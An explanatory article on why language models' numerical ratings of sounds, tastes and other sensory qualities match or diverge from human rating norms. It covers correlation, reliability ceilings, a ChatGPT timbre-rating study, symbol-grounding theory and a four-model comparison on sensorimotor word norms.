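# Why language models' ratings of sounds, smells and other sensory qualities can differ from people's

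## How sensory qualities are rated and how agreement is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Psychologists have begun asking these programs questions they used to ask only people, including how bright an oboe sounds, how sour a lemon tastes and how alike two smells are. The models answer with numbers, which sometimes follow people's ratings closely and sometimes do not. Researchers disagree about why. This is most puzzling for text-trained models, which learn only from written text. Multimodal models also train on images, sound or both, which raises the question of whether the extra data helps.

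A listener rating a low bassoon note hears it through headphones for about two seconds, then types a number from 1 to 5 for how "deep" it is. Later she does the same for "woody" and "nasal". A text-trained model given the same job receives a line of text containing the words "bassoon, low register", the three descriptions and the scale, and returns three numbers. In a table of results, both sets of numbers look like answers to the same question, although the model rated the note from a written description.

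When people and models rate an instrument's sound, they are answering rather different questions. In *Timbre Semantic Associations Vary Both Between and Within Instruments*, Reymore, Noble and colleagues (2023) had 540 people, recruited online, listen to and rate eight instruments, from flute to vibraphone. They never told the listeners what was playing, and estimated from a few check questions that between half and three quarters could recognise the instruments to some extent. So many people rated sounds they could not name, whereas a model rates an instrument from its name without hearing it. The listeners also judged a particular recording of a particular pitch, while a model has to rate something like a typical low bassoon note.

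The context for the ratings also differs between studies. Reymore and colleagues played each listener short clips of all 24 notes at the start, then had them rate all 24 on one description before moving to the next. Each listener had therefore heard the deepest note before rating any note's depth. In *The language of sounds unheard*, Siedenburg and Saitis (2023) gave the task to a chatbot, and each conversation covered a single instrument.

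### Timbre, register and scales

Perceptual qualities are properties that people judge through a sense, such as brightness of tone, sourness and hue. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes a flute from an oboe when both play the same note, equally loud and equally long. The American National Standards Institute defines it roughly as whatever lets a listener tell apart two sounds of the same loudness and pitch. This definition is often criticized, and the psychologist Albert Bregman complained that it amounts to "not loudness and not pitch".

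Siedenburg and McAdams (2017) quote that complaint in *Four Distinctions for the Auditory "Wastebasket" of Timbre* and add that timbre belongs to the sensation, not to the physical tone. A microphone can therefore record a note's spectrum but not its woodiness, and ratings of woodiness can only be checked against what people report. They also deny that the bassoon has a single timbre, because its sound changes with pitch, playing effort, articulation and fingering. The phrase "bassoon, low register" thus covers many sounds, and two people who imagine it may imagine different ones.

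Register means the low, middle or high part of an instrument's own range, so the same pitch can be high register on the bassoon and low register on the flute. Pitch height is how high or low a note is, regardless of the instrument. Reymore and colleagues found that pitch height alone explained 54% of the variance in ratings of "deep, thick, heavy", while register alone explained 29%. Pitch height had some advantage because it was divided into nine categories and register into only three. A prompt that gives only the register leaves out the better predictor, and the model can infer pitch height only from what it has learned about how low each instrument goes.

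A semantic scale is a numbered scale anchored by words. In the listening study, 1 meant that a description does not apply at all, 3 that it "describes moderately well" and 5 that it "describes extremely well". Most of the 20 scales combined two or three words, such as "nasal, buzzy, pinched", and listeners were told to go by whichever word fitted best. According to *A Model of the Cognitive Linguistics of Musical Instrument Timbre Qualia*, the words came from 23 musicians who described 20 imagined instruments. Another 460 people rated the same instruments with that vocabulary, and the 20 scales were derived from their ratings. A further 243 people then used the scales to rate 34 instruments. Published averages of such ratings, covering many words or stimuli and many people, are called rating norms, and a model's answers are usually judged by how well they match them.

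Listeners agreed much more on some ratings than on others. The deepest sound in the listening study was the low cello, with a mean of 4.76 and a standard deviation (the typical distance of one person's score from the mean) of 0.64. The low cello was also the woodiest, but with a mean of only 3.35 and a standard deviation of 1.46. The most nasal sound was the low trombone, although oboes are often described as nasal. Its mean was 3.06, so on average listeners rated no sound much more than moderately nasal.

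Part of the difficulty is that English, like most Western languages, has few general adjectives made for sound. Siedenburg and Saitis give "loud", "soft" and "shrill" as examples, and point out that "bright", "dark", "rough" and "smooth" are borrowed from sight and touch. "Warm" is also borrowed, and calling a note "high" is a spatial metaphor. These borrowings are not arbitrary, since people asked to pair notes with colours tend to match higher notes with lighter colours. Still, in the text a model is trained on, "bright" presumably describes light, colour or intelligence far more often than the sound of an instrument.

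### Correlation

Researchers usually compare a model's ratings with people's by computing a correlation, written r, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. In the invented example below, listeners and two models have rated five notes for brightness.

| Note | Listeners' mean | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3 | 2 |
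| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5 | 3 |

The first step in calculating r for model A is to subtract each column's average (2.6 for the listeners and 3.6 for the model) from its entries, which leaves each entry's distance above or below average. Multiplying the two distances for each note and adding the products gives 4.90. Squaring the distances and adding them within each column gives 4.70 and 5.20, and the square root of the product of these two sums is 4.94. Dividing 4.90 by 4.94 gives r = 0.99.

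Model A is nonetheless a full point too high on average. Model B misses by less than half a point on average, but its r is only 0.88 because it gives the three brightest notes the same score. The first step in calculating r subtracts each column's average, which removes model A's constant offset. Stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change r either. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) recommends a measure such as mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) when predictions need to be in the same units as the data. Siedenburg and Saitis found such an offset in a chatbot whose scores for "sparkling, brilliant, bright" correlated with the listeners' at 0.81 but were well above them.

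Some studies report a rank correlation, written ρ, which replaces each score with its rank before doing the same calculation. This also discards the spacing between scores, so ρ measures only how closely the two sets of ratings agree on the order of the items.

### How far people agree with one another

A correlation of 0.6 between a model's ratings and people's may be poor or excellent, depending on how well people agree with each other. The usual measure of that agreement is the inter-rater correlation, which compares the scores of every pair of raters on the same items. In the listening data, which had 540 listeners and therefore 145,530 pairs, the median correlation across the 20 scales was 0.20.

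The average ratings in the same data are nevertheless very stable. When Siedenburg and Saitis split the 540 participants into musicians and nonmusicians, the mean ratings of the two groups correlated at 0.97.

Averaging accounts for the gap. Suppose each person's score is the sum of a reaction that all listeners share and a private error. If two listeners correlate at 0.20, the shared part makes up one fifth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and the error four fifths, so there are four parts of error to one of signal. Averaging over 50 people leaves the signal as it was and divides the error variance by 50, which brings four parts down to 0.08. The signal is now 1 part in 1.08, or about 0.93 of the total. This fraction is the reliability of the average. Charles Spearman and William Brown, two British psychologists, published the general formula separately in 1910:

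reliability of the mean of k raters = kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

With r = 0.20 and k = 50, that is 10 / 10.8, or 0.93 again. Five raters would give 0.56, and 540 would give 0.99. Spearman and Brown had mental tests in mind, where k is the factor by which a test is lengthened, but the same algebra applies to raters. Software such as IRR2FPR's *spearman_brown_formula* (2024) takes the number of raters directly. Instead of correlating every pair of raters, researchers can split the raters into two random halves, correlate the halves' average ratings, and apply the formula with k = 2.

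The formula assumes that all raters have the same underlying reaction and that their errors are independent and equally large. Neither assumption is safe for a word like "brassy". If half the listeners take it to mean "like a trumpet" and the other half "harsh", a large enough crowd will still produce a mean that another such crowd would reproduce, but that mean won't reflect either understanding of the word. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* gives the example of sexing young chickens, where mistakes lean slightly towards the other sex and so never cancel out. This problem is greater for a model, because asking it 50 times and taking the mean smooths out the randomness in its replies but doesn't remove any mistake it makes every time.

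Noise in either set of ratings pulls the correlation (r) between them towards zero. Spearman showed in 1904 that the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Even if the true correlation were 1, the observed one would only equal that square root, so this is the highest correlation a study can expect, known as the human ceiling. Suppose that a model's ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the human averages 0.9. The product is 0.45 and its square root is 0.67, so a reported r of 0.60 would be close to the best result the data allow.

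One can also divide 0.60 by 0.67 and report a "corrected" correlation of 0.89. Psychometricians disagree about this practice. The chapter cites Schmidt and Hunter, who want every measure corrected this way, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who prefer to include the error in an explicit statistical model. A corrected correlation is only as accurate as the reliability estimates used to calculate it, and according to *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient*, the split-half estimate can perform poorly when the halves barely correlate.

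For a predictor with no noise of its own, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability of the human ratings, so it rises as more people's ratings are averaged. In the study above, the ceiling is about 0.45 (the square root of 0.20) for predicting one listener's ratings, 0.96 for the mean of 50 listeners, and above 0.99 for the mean of all 540. A model that correlates at 0.40 with individual listeners would be doing twice as well as a second listener does. This wouldn't show that it hears better than people, because the second listener's ratings contain their own error and a noise-free model's don't. If a model's correlation with the mean of all 540 listeners is well below the ceiling, noise in the human averages can't explain the gap.

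Representational similarity analysis tests whether two sets of ratings, or a set of ratings and the activity inside a brain or a model, treat the same pairs of items as alike. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* introduces it with two cities, Madison in Wisconsin and São Paulo, which differ enormously in size but may still resemble each other in layout. The procedure described in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) starts by computing how different each item is from every other item within one source, which gives 276 pairs for 24 notes. The analyst does the same for the second source and correlates the two lists of differences, normally by rank, because there is seldom reason to expect more than the same ordering. Nili and colleagues also estimate a ceiling from how well each person's differences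 match the group's. The method needs no common scale and ignores constant offsets, but it also ignores direction, so a model that rated every bright note dark and every dark note bright, by the same margins, would match people's ratings perfectly on this measure.

There are three possible explanations when a model's ratings fall short of the ceiling. The first is that the model has no senses, so its words lack grounding, a link to the things they name that doesn't depend on other words. The second is that the written record is rich but uneven, so the model rates qualities well when people describe them often and consistently, and goes wrong on the rest. The third is that the ratings don't accurately reflect what the model knows, because the elicitation (the prompt, the scale and the answer format) distorts them.

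## What happened when a chatbot rated instruments it could not hear

Reymore and colleagues had asked listeners to rate the sounds of eight orchestral instruments, each in three registers, on 20 scales. In February 2023 Siedenburg and Saitis gave the same task to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about three months earlier, but supplied only the names of the instruments and registers. Its ratings followed the listeners' closely on a few scales and were unrelated to them on others.

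### The scales and the listeners

The 20 scales came from interviews in which musicians described instruments they were imagining. Reymore and the musicologist David Huron published this work in 2020. Reymore explains in *Instrument Qualia, Timbre Trait Profiles, and Semantic Orchestration Analysis* (2021) that the transcripts contained 77 kinds of description, and that a larger group of musicians then rated the instruments on each. Principal component analysis, which combines measurements that tend to rise and fall together, reduced the 77 to 20, with some help from extra polls. Some of the 20 had as many as seven words, which Reymore and colleagues cut to three at most for the listening study.

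That study recruited 590 people and dropped 50, mostly because they ran out of time or gave answers that looked random. Of the remaining 540, 81% called themselves nonmusicians, so most of the people using the scales had less musical training than the people who had supplied the words.

The sounds came from a commercial library of recordings by professional players. The researchers trimmed each note to a second and a half plus its natural decay and adjusted all 24 to the same loudness. The players used standard technique on every instrument except the vibraphone, which was played with a bow instead of the usual mallets so that all eight instruments would make a sustained sound.

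### The prompt

*When ChatGPT talks timbre* (Saitis and Siedenburg, 2023), a short conference paper on the same experiment, includes the prompt. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rate how well each of the 20 descriptions applied to the sound of a named instrument for a low, middle and high note, using the listeners' scale of 1 to 5. They requested a table with a row for each description and a column for each register. They collected 50 rounds of ratings in separate chats and treated each round as one human rater. They discarded four rounds with many missing answers, which left 46.

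After the table, the chatbot added that its ratings were "based on general observations and typical characteristics" of the instrument's sound. That fairly describes what the task allowed, but it isn't evidence of how the model produced its numbers, because the model generated the remark the same way it generated the ratings.

The chatbot can't have been repeating the listeners' averages, because its training text ended before the last quarter of 2021 and the listening data appeared in early 2023. Saitis and Siedenburg contrast this with an earlier study of similarity judgments, which compared a model with timbre and loudness data that had been in print for years. But Reymore and Huron's scales came out before the cutoff, so the training text may have included some discussion of them.

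### Agreement on single scales

Siedenburg and Saitis found that the chatbot's average ratings correlated reliably with the listeners' on 12 of the 20 scales. The conference paper focuses on the five scales where instrument and register explained the most variance in the listeners' ratings. This is sensible because a model can only match differences between sounds that the listeners reported. The table shows the chatbot's results on those five scales beside the share of variance that pitch height explained in the listening study.

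| Scale | Variance in listeners' ratings explained by pitch height | Chatbot's correlation with listeners' averages |
|---|---|---|
| deep, thick, heavy | 54% | 0.86 |
| sparkling, brilliant, bright | 29% | 0.81 |
| shrill, harsh, noisy | 20% | above 0.41 |
| raspy, grainy, gravelly | 20% | above 0.41 |
| projecting, commanding, powerful | 13% | no better than chance |

The chatbot did best on the scales that depend most on pitch. The prompt told it whether each note was low, middle or high, so it could have partly matched people's ratings of "deep" without knowing anything about timbre. Register alone explained 29% of the variance in those ratings and pitch height explained 54%, so register accounts for at most 29/54 of the variance between the 24 sounds. By this rough calculation, a rule that gives one score to every low note, another to every middle note and a third to every high note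 could reach a correlation of at most about 0.73, the square root of that fraction. The limit for "sparkling" is also about 0.73, since register alone explained 16% of the variance and instrument and register together explained 30%.

The chatbot's 0.86 and 0.81 are better than this, so it must also have used something about the instruments, though perhaps little more than the fact that cellos play lower than flutes. Much of its success on its two best scales still came from information in the prompt.

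The confidence intervals in the conference paper are also too narrow for some purposes. Saitis and Siedenburg calculated the interval for "sparkling", 0.73 to 0.87, by repeatedly redrawing the chats at random. It therefore measures how much the result depends on which chats they collected, but not the uncertainty from using only 24 sounds. The standard formula for a correlation over 24 items gives 0.60 to 0.91 for the same result. For a correlation of 0.41 it gives 0.01 to 0.70, so the matches on "shrill" and "raspy" could be anything from negligible to strong.

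The failure on "projecting, commanding, powerful" probably has something to do with loudness. Reymore's summary labels the original dimension "direct/loud", but the listeners heard 24 notes of equal loudness and had to judge power from tone alone. They rated the low cello highest, with an average of 3.97. Anyone who has read about orchestras would probably choose the trumpet or trombone, which can drown out a cello. The chatbot had no way of knowing that the researchers had made the notes equally loud.

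### Agreement between chats and between people

Siedenburg and Saitis also measured how well the raters within each group agreed. Across the 20 scales, the median inter-rater correlation was 0.26 between chats and 0.20 between people. They had not expected the chatbot's ratings to vary between conversations about as much as ratings vary between people.

The variation among the 46 chats depends on a setting called the sampling temperature, so the chats are not equivalent to a crowd of 46 people. Language models choose each word partly at random, and the temperature controls how often they pick a less likely one. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, so the 46 tables would have been almost identical and the correlation between them close to 1. The correlation of 0.26 is therefore partly a result of the temperature OpenAI chose. ChatGPT users could not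 change the temperature at the time, which Siedenburg and Saitis list among the limits of their study.

Comparing the chats with different people is also questionable, because all the chats came from one model. A closer human equivalent is one listener rating the same sounds again. Jasiński (2026), in *PolSeT*, had 105 people rate 18 sounds on eight scales between opposite Polish words, such as those for dark and bright. He played five of the sounds twice without telling them, and each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.65 on average. This figure isn't strictly comparable with Siedenburg and Saitis's, because it pools all eight scales and they calculated theirs one scale at a time. Still, it suggests that the chatbot was less consistent with itself than a typical listener is.

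On some scales a chat and a person agreed as well as two people did. For "deep" the median correlation was about 0.65 for two people, two chats or one of each. The medians for "sparkling" were also similar to each other, but lower, at around 0.38. On the other three scales in the table above, the median correlations between two people and between two chats were above 0.29, but the correlation between a chat and a person was close to zero.

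That last result is consistent with the correlations above 0.41 for "shrill" and "raspy", because those compare averages, and individual ratings contain much more noise. By Spearman's formula from the previous section, if two people's ratings correlate at 0.29 and two chats' ratings do too, a true correlation of 0.41 between chats' and people's ratings shrinks to 0.41 × 0.29, or 0.12, for a single chat and a single person.

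Agreement between raters depended mostly on how much a scale separated the 24 sounds. Saitis and Siedenburg found that, across scales, the spread of the sounds' average ratings correlated with agreement at 0.99 for people and 0.98 for chats. When the average ratings are nearly the same, most of the variation in one person's ratings is error particular to that person, which doesn't correlate with other people's errors. A low correlation between raters can therefore mean that the word confuses them or that the sounds don't differ much in the quality it names.

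### "Brassy, metallic"

Chats and people differed most in how consistently they rated instruments on the "brassy, metallic" scale. Ratings from different chats had a correlation of 0.72, well above the chats' median for all scales, while the correlation between different people's ratings was close to zero.

The listeners' averages for this scale ran only from 2.21 to 2.96, the narrowest range of the 20, even though a trumpet and a trombone were among the instruments. Reymore and colleagues found that neither instrument nor register significantly predicted the ratings, and that the two together explained 1% of the variance. All three trombone notes scored about the same as the high violin.

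They suggest several reasons. Brassiness may depend on how loudly and in what way someone plays, which the study did not vary. Musicians and nonmusicians may also understand the word differently, and the scale came from the musicians. One could add that listeners were free to go by either of the scale's two words, so some may have rated "metallic" and others "brassy". Between a quarter and a half of the listeners probably could not recognise the instruments, so they could not have reasoned that a trombone is a brass instrument and so must sound brassy.

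The chatbot could hardly avoid that inference, because the prompt named the instrument. The trumpet and trombone are called "brass instruments" in English, and that phrase will have appeared many times in the text the model was trained on. If every chat gave those two high scores and the strings and woodwinds low ones, the chats would agree strongly with one another. This is the most likely explanation for the 0.72 correlation, although that figure alone doesn't show which instruments scored high.

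The mismatch shows that agreement between chats is not evidence of accuracy. The chats could have agreed because they shared an association between words, and averaging ratings from more chats would only have made that association clearer.

It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot was wrong about brassiness, because the listeners' ratings gave no clear standard to judge it by. How weak depends on how close to zero the correlation between two listeners was. If it was exactly zero, the listeners' average ratings would be pure noise, but if it was 0.01, the Spearman–Brown formula would give the averages of 540 raters a reliability of 0.85, and the small differences between the sounds would be real.

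The result also doesn't show that the chatbot failed because it cannot hear, since the listeners could hear and still disagreed about which sounds were brassy. A more informative test would ask people to rate the instruments from their names alone. If their ratings matched the chatbot's, the difference would come from using names instead of sounds, rather than from being unable to hear.

### Three factors that do not match

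Siedenburg and Saitis also asked whether the 20 scales were correlated with one another in the same way in the chatbot's ratings as in people's. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations between many measured ones. If sounds that score high on "shrill" also score high on "percussive" and low on "hollow", a single factor could represent all three scales.

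The analysis starts from the correlations between all 190 pairs of the 20 scales. It then finds factors that reproduce those correlations as closely as possible and gives each scale a loading on each factor. A loading near 1 or -1 means the scale follows the factor closely, in the same or the opposite direction, and a loading near 0 means it barely follows it. Saitis and Siedenburg chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more than factors from random data would. They then rotated the factors, choosing new axes through the same space so that each scale loads mainly on one factor.

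Both sets of ratings gave three factors, which accounted for 82% of the variance in the listeners' ratings and 70% in the chatbot's. But the two spaces were unrelated, with an overall correlation of -0.07 and an interval from -0.17 to 0.25. Even the best match between one listener factor and one chatbot factor was only 0.38. These are some of the loadings:

| Scale | Listeners: factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Chatbot: factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
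|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deep, thick, heavy | -0.59 | 0.64 | 0.19 | -0.62 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| sparkling, brilliant, bright | 0.59 | -0.63 | -0.21 | 0.69 | -0.08 | -0.53 |
| pure, clear, clean | 0.98 | -0.03 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| projecting, commanding, powerful | -0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.88 | -0.01 | 0.12 |
| brassy, metallic | -0.17 | 0.25 | -0.27 | 0.27 | -0.84 | 0.13 |

The chatbot matched people on 12 scales but still arranged the scales in an unrelated way, partly because the analysis uses every scale. Only 66 of the 190 pairs consist of two scales that matched, and the other 124 include at least one of the eight that did not. For example, "brassy, metallic" loads only weakly on the listeners' factors, because their average ratings for it hardly varied. In the chatbot's ratings it has the largest loading on the second factor, so a scale on which people had no consensus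 helps to define the chatbot's space.

Another reason is that a model can match people moderately well on each of two scales and still relate the scales very differently. A correlation can be pictured as an angle between two arrows, with r equal to the cosine of the angle. Arrows pointing the same way have r = 1, arrows at right angles have r = 0, and arrows 60 degrees apart have r = 0.5. Suppose people's ratings on two scales are 60 degrees apart, and the model's ratings on each scale are 60 degrees from people's. If the model's two arrows are turned outwards from people's in opposite directions, they are 180 degrees apart. The model then correlates at 0.5 with people on both scales, but it rates two qualities as opposites when people find them fairly similar.

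Correlations of 0.86 and 0.81 correspond to angles of only about 31 and 36 degrees, which leaves much less room for this. Accordingly, "deep" and "sparkling" have almost exactly opposite loadings in both halves of the table. The chatbot and the listeners share a scale from deep to bright, but it lies across factors 1 and 2 for the listeners and mainly across factors 1 and 3 for the chatbot, so comparing one factor with another can easily miss it.

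The -0.07 may not mean much, because the order, sign and rotation of factors are partly arbitrary and the conference paper doesn't explain how it calculated the overall figure. Correlating its two full tables of loadings entry by entry gives about 0.23, which is also weak. Averages for 24 sounds are also very little data for estimating 190 correlations, so a different choice of instruments might have produced different factors even for people.

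Changing the axes cannot remove all of the disagreement, however. "Pure" and "projecting" lie at opposite ends of the listeners' first factor but side by side on the chatbot's, and no rotation of the listeners' factors would put the two words close together. Listeners also tended to rate projecting sounds as raspy and nasal, while the chatbot tended to rate them as focused, clear and open, which is closer to what a music teacher might mean by a sound that projects.

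### What the comparison leaves open

Siedenburg and Saitis acknowledge that rating an instrument's name is a different task from rating a recording of it. The vibraphone is an extreme case, since most writing about it presumably describes playing it with mallets, not a bow.

They also had reasons to think the scales suited a chatbot. Musicians had produced the words by imagining typical sounds, and the chatbot likewise had to rely on some general idea of an instrument. Saitis and Siedenburg cite a 2004 study in which people judged how much sounds differ, and their judgments of imagined sounds correlated strongly with their judgments of heard ones. *A Model of the Cognitive Linguistics of Musical Instrument Timbre Qualia* reports "only minimal differences" in how people apply the scales to imagined and recorded sounds.

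In *Variations in timbre qualia with register and dynamics in the oboe and French horn* (2021), Reymore had 47 music students rate recordings of the two instruments and compared their ratings with those of other people who had imagined the instruments. On a seven-point scale, the averages differed by 0.69 for the oboe and 1.10 for the horn. The largest gap was 2.47 points, for how "soft" and "singing" the horn was. Reymore suspects that people imagining a horn think of soaring melodies in a concert hall, whereas the students heard isolated notes recorded up close in a small, dry room.

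On most scales, people who imagined the sounds also gave higher ratings than people who heard recordings. The chatbot's ratings of "sparkling" were too high as well, perhaps for the same reason. Comparing the chatbot with the 243 people who rated imagined instruments could test this, although those people rated each instrument as a whole and not by register.

The format of the answers is another limit. The chatbot produced all 60 ratings for an instrument in one reply, and the numbers a language model has already written can influence the ones that follow. Once it has written a 5 for "deep" in the low register, an obvious way to continue is with a lower number for the middle register and a still lower one for the high register. Other researchers now ask for one rating at a time. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) did this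 with five models and 766 words so that earlier ratings would not influence later ones.

### The missing repeat

Saitis and Siedenburg called their study a snapshot of one version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had already released its successor, GPT-4, when they wrote the conference paper, and the model they tested is now long out of date. They hoped researchers would track how the results change between models, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026.

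The closest recent papers test something different. *Structural and Representational Agency in LLM-Driven Timbre Generation and Interpolation* (2026) asked two newer language models to predict features of a synthesiser's sound for 52 concepts, with the temperature at zero and worked examples in the prompt. The models had to predict measurements that software takes from a recording, whereas Siedenburg and Saitis used listeners' ratings. *Predicting Timbre Traits for Interpretable Assessment of Musical Sound Synthesizers* (2026) uses Reymore's 20 scales, but it trains a program to predict them from audio. *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?* (2025) compared four models that link text to sound with people's ratings of instruments. The best model's average correlation was only 0.117 across 16 descriptions, so access to sound did not guarantee a good match.

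The test would be easy to repeat, but models trained since 2023 may have been trained on the listening study and the paper comparing it with ChatGPT, so a repeat would lack the original's protection against memorised answers. Newer listening data would help. Jasiński has released every individual rating from his 105 listeners, along with the recordings, and notes that earlier timbre studies often published only averages.

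## The view that ratings fail because the model has no senses

The simplest explanation for why ChatGPT's ratings match people's poorly is that it has no senses and so has never, for example, heard a trombone. Two bodies of theory support this view, one about how words get their meaning and one about what people do when they think of a sound or a taste. Neither was developed to explain ratings, so each needs an extra step to predict which ratings a model will get wrong.

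### Symbol grounding

The best-known form of the question about words comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990). The psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself, when it handles them only by their shapes and people supply the interpretation. He compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so a reader who starts with none never learns what any of them refers to.

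*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that Harnad's solution starts from the senses. Sensory representations let a creature tell things apart and recognise them, and the names of what it recognises form a basic set of grounded words. All other words can then get their meaning from combinations of these. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra looks like. The basic set may be small, but a text-trained model lacks even that. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, cite an estimate of at least 1% of words, or about 400.

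In 1990, Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that he hoped to solve the grounding problem by combining such programs with neural networks. A language model is a neural network, but Harnad wanted the network to connect words to sensory input, which a model trained only on text doesn't get.

*Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025) applies the argument to ChatGPT in a dialogue with GPT-4. Harnad holds that learning a word from other words depends on having learned some words directly, and that a chatbot has learned none directly. But he is surprised by how well chatbots do, and guesses that language at very large scale has regularities that partly make up for this lack.

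This argument is about understanding, but a model could give accurate ratings without understanding. Harnad distinguishes a machine that matches people's verbal abilities from a robot that also matches how they deal with the physical world, and he credits GPT-4 with the verbal kind of ability. Typing a 4 for "nasal" is a verbal act, so his theory allows for a chatbot that reproduces listeners' average ratings without understanding anything. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers doubts that understanding requires senses, and adds that models trained on images have some sensory grounding anyway.

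### Grounded cognition

Grounded cognition, a research programme in psychology, offers a reason why lacking senses might matter. Barsalou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition*, contrasts it with the traditional picture of thought as a separate module between perception and action. In his theory of perceptual symbol systems, the brain stores fragments of what a person has seen, heard and felt, and thinking of a thing reactivates them in combination. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, give the example of an apple, which people represent by reactivating the sight of red, the sweet taste and the crunch of a bite. They argue that a language model has learned only that "apple" often occurs near "red", so for the model the colour lies "somewhere between apple, communist, sunrise, and wine".

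On this account, a person who rates an imagined bassoon for woodiness partly replays the sound in their mind and judges what they hear. The replay can include details that nobody has written down, which a text-trained model would have to guess. If this account is right, models' ratings should be worse the more a question depends on the senses or the body, and giving a model one sense should help most with questions about that sense.

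The evidence that people replay sounds is mixed. *Auditory perception modulated by word reading* (Cao, Klepp and colleagues, 2016) found that verbs about sound helped people detect sounds while they decided whether strings of letters were words, but only if they did well at the reading task. *Task-Dependent Recruitment of Modality-Specific and Multimodal Regions during Conceptual Processing*, a brain imaging study, found that sound-related words produced no detectable extra activity when people only had to recognise them as words. When people judged whether the words were related to sound, the activity overlapped with activity from hearing real objects, but not with the early auditory areas that respond to meaningless noise. This partly supports the replay account, since rating a word's sound also means thinking about sound. *Processing of Action and Sound Verbs in Context* is less favourable,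 because sound verbs activated areas outside the auditory cortex, many of them involved in movement.

According to Friedrich and colleagues, most researchers now accept a hybrid view, in which people represent concepts partly by re-enacting experience and partly in formats not tied to any sense. Friedrich and colleagues support the general approach but complain that its theories became too detailed too early, which makes them hard to refute. The hybrid view weakens the prediction that language models' ratings will fail because the models have no senses, since it allows people to answer some questions about the senses without re-enacting experience.

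### Four models and 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of these predictions in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using two sets of human ratings. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on general features such as valence (how good or bad the thing is), arousal (how exciting it is) and concreteness. For *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019), 3,500 people rated 39,707 words from 0 to 5 for how strongly they experience each one through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, or sensations inside the body, such as hunger.

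Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings with those of four models on seven Glasgow features, six senses and five body parts. For the senses and body parts, they used the 4,442 words that appear in both sets. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, had trained only on text, while their successors, GPT-4 and Gemini, had also trained on images. Each model rated the words in lists four times at a temperature of zero. When asked "to what extent do you experience" a word through a sense, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead.

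On most of the seven general features, the models' average ratings had a rank correlation above 0.50 with people's. Agreement was significantly weaker for the senses and the body. Xu and colleagues then tested whether single runs of a model correlated detectably less with individual people than people did with each other. The table counts the dimensions on which they did not, meaning the model matched people as well as people matched each other.

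| Model | General features (7) | Senses (6) | Body parts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The totals match the first prediction. Sample size can't explain this, because Xu and colleagues had 22,730 pairs of people for each general feature and only 105 for each sense. A shortfall is harder to detect with fewer pairs, so the smaller samples should have made the models look better on the senses.

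But all four matches on the senses came from GPT-4, and they don't correspond to what it could perceive. Xu and colleagues measured each gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them. GPT-4's gap was 0.05 for taste, 0.11 for interoception and 0.30 for smell. On vision and touch, it agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with each other. Its largest gap was 1.11, for hearing. GPT-4 had no more experience of taste than of sound, so a lack of senses can't by itself explain why it matched people on taste but not on hearing. Gemini had trained on images and video, yet its gap for vision was 1.79.

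The decline was also less regular when Xu and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. For the OpenAI models, similarity to people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general features, and about 0.21 lower for the body parts. For the Google models, it was already about 0.23 lower for the senses and did not fall further for the body parts.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' poor results on body-related ratings. People may seldom describe movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. Only the second explanation involves missing senses, but both predict low scores.

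### Gains from training on images

The second prediction was that adding a sense should help most where that sense matters. Xu and colleagues tested it by comparing each image-trained model with its text-trained predecessor. They measured how visual each of the 18 dimensions is by how strongly people's ratings on it correlate with their ratings for vision, ignoring the sign of the correlation. Imageability scored 0.69, concreteness 0.62 and taste 0.01.

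They then measured how much closer to people's ratings the newer model was on each dimension. Subtracting one correlation from another would understate progress near the top of the scale, so they first applied the Fisher transformation, which stretches correlations as they approach 1:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For valence, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. After Fisher's z-transformation, these are 1.47 and 1.66, a gain of 0.19. For concreteness, the correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.93, a gain of 0.77 on the transformed scale. Concreteness is much more visual than valence, so this pair fits the prediction.

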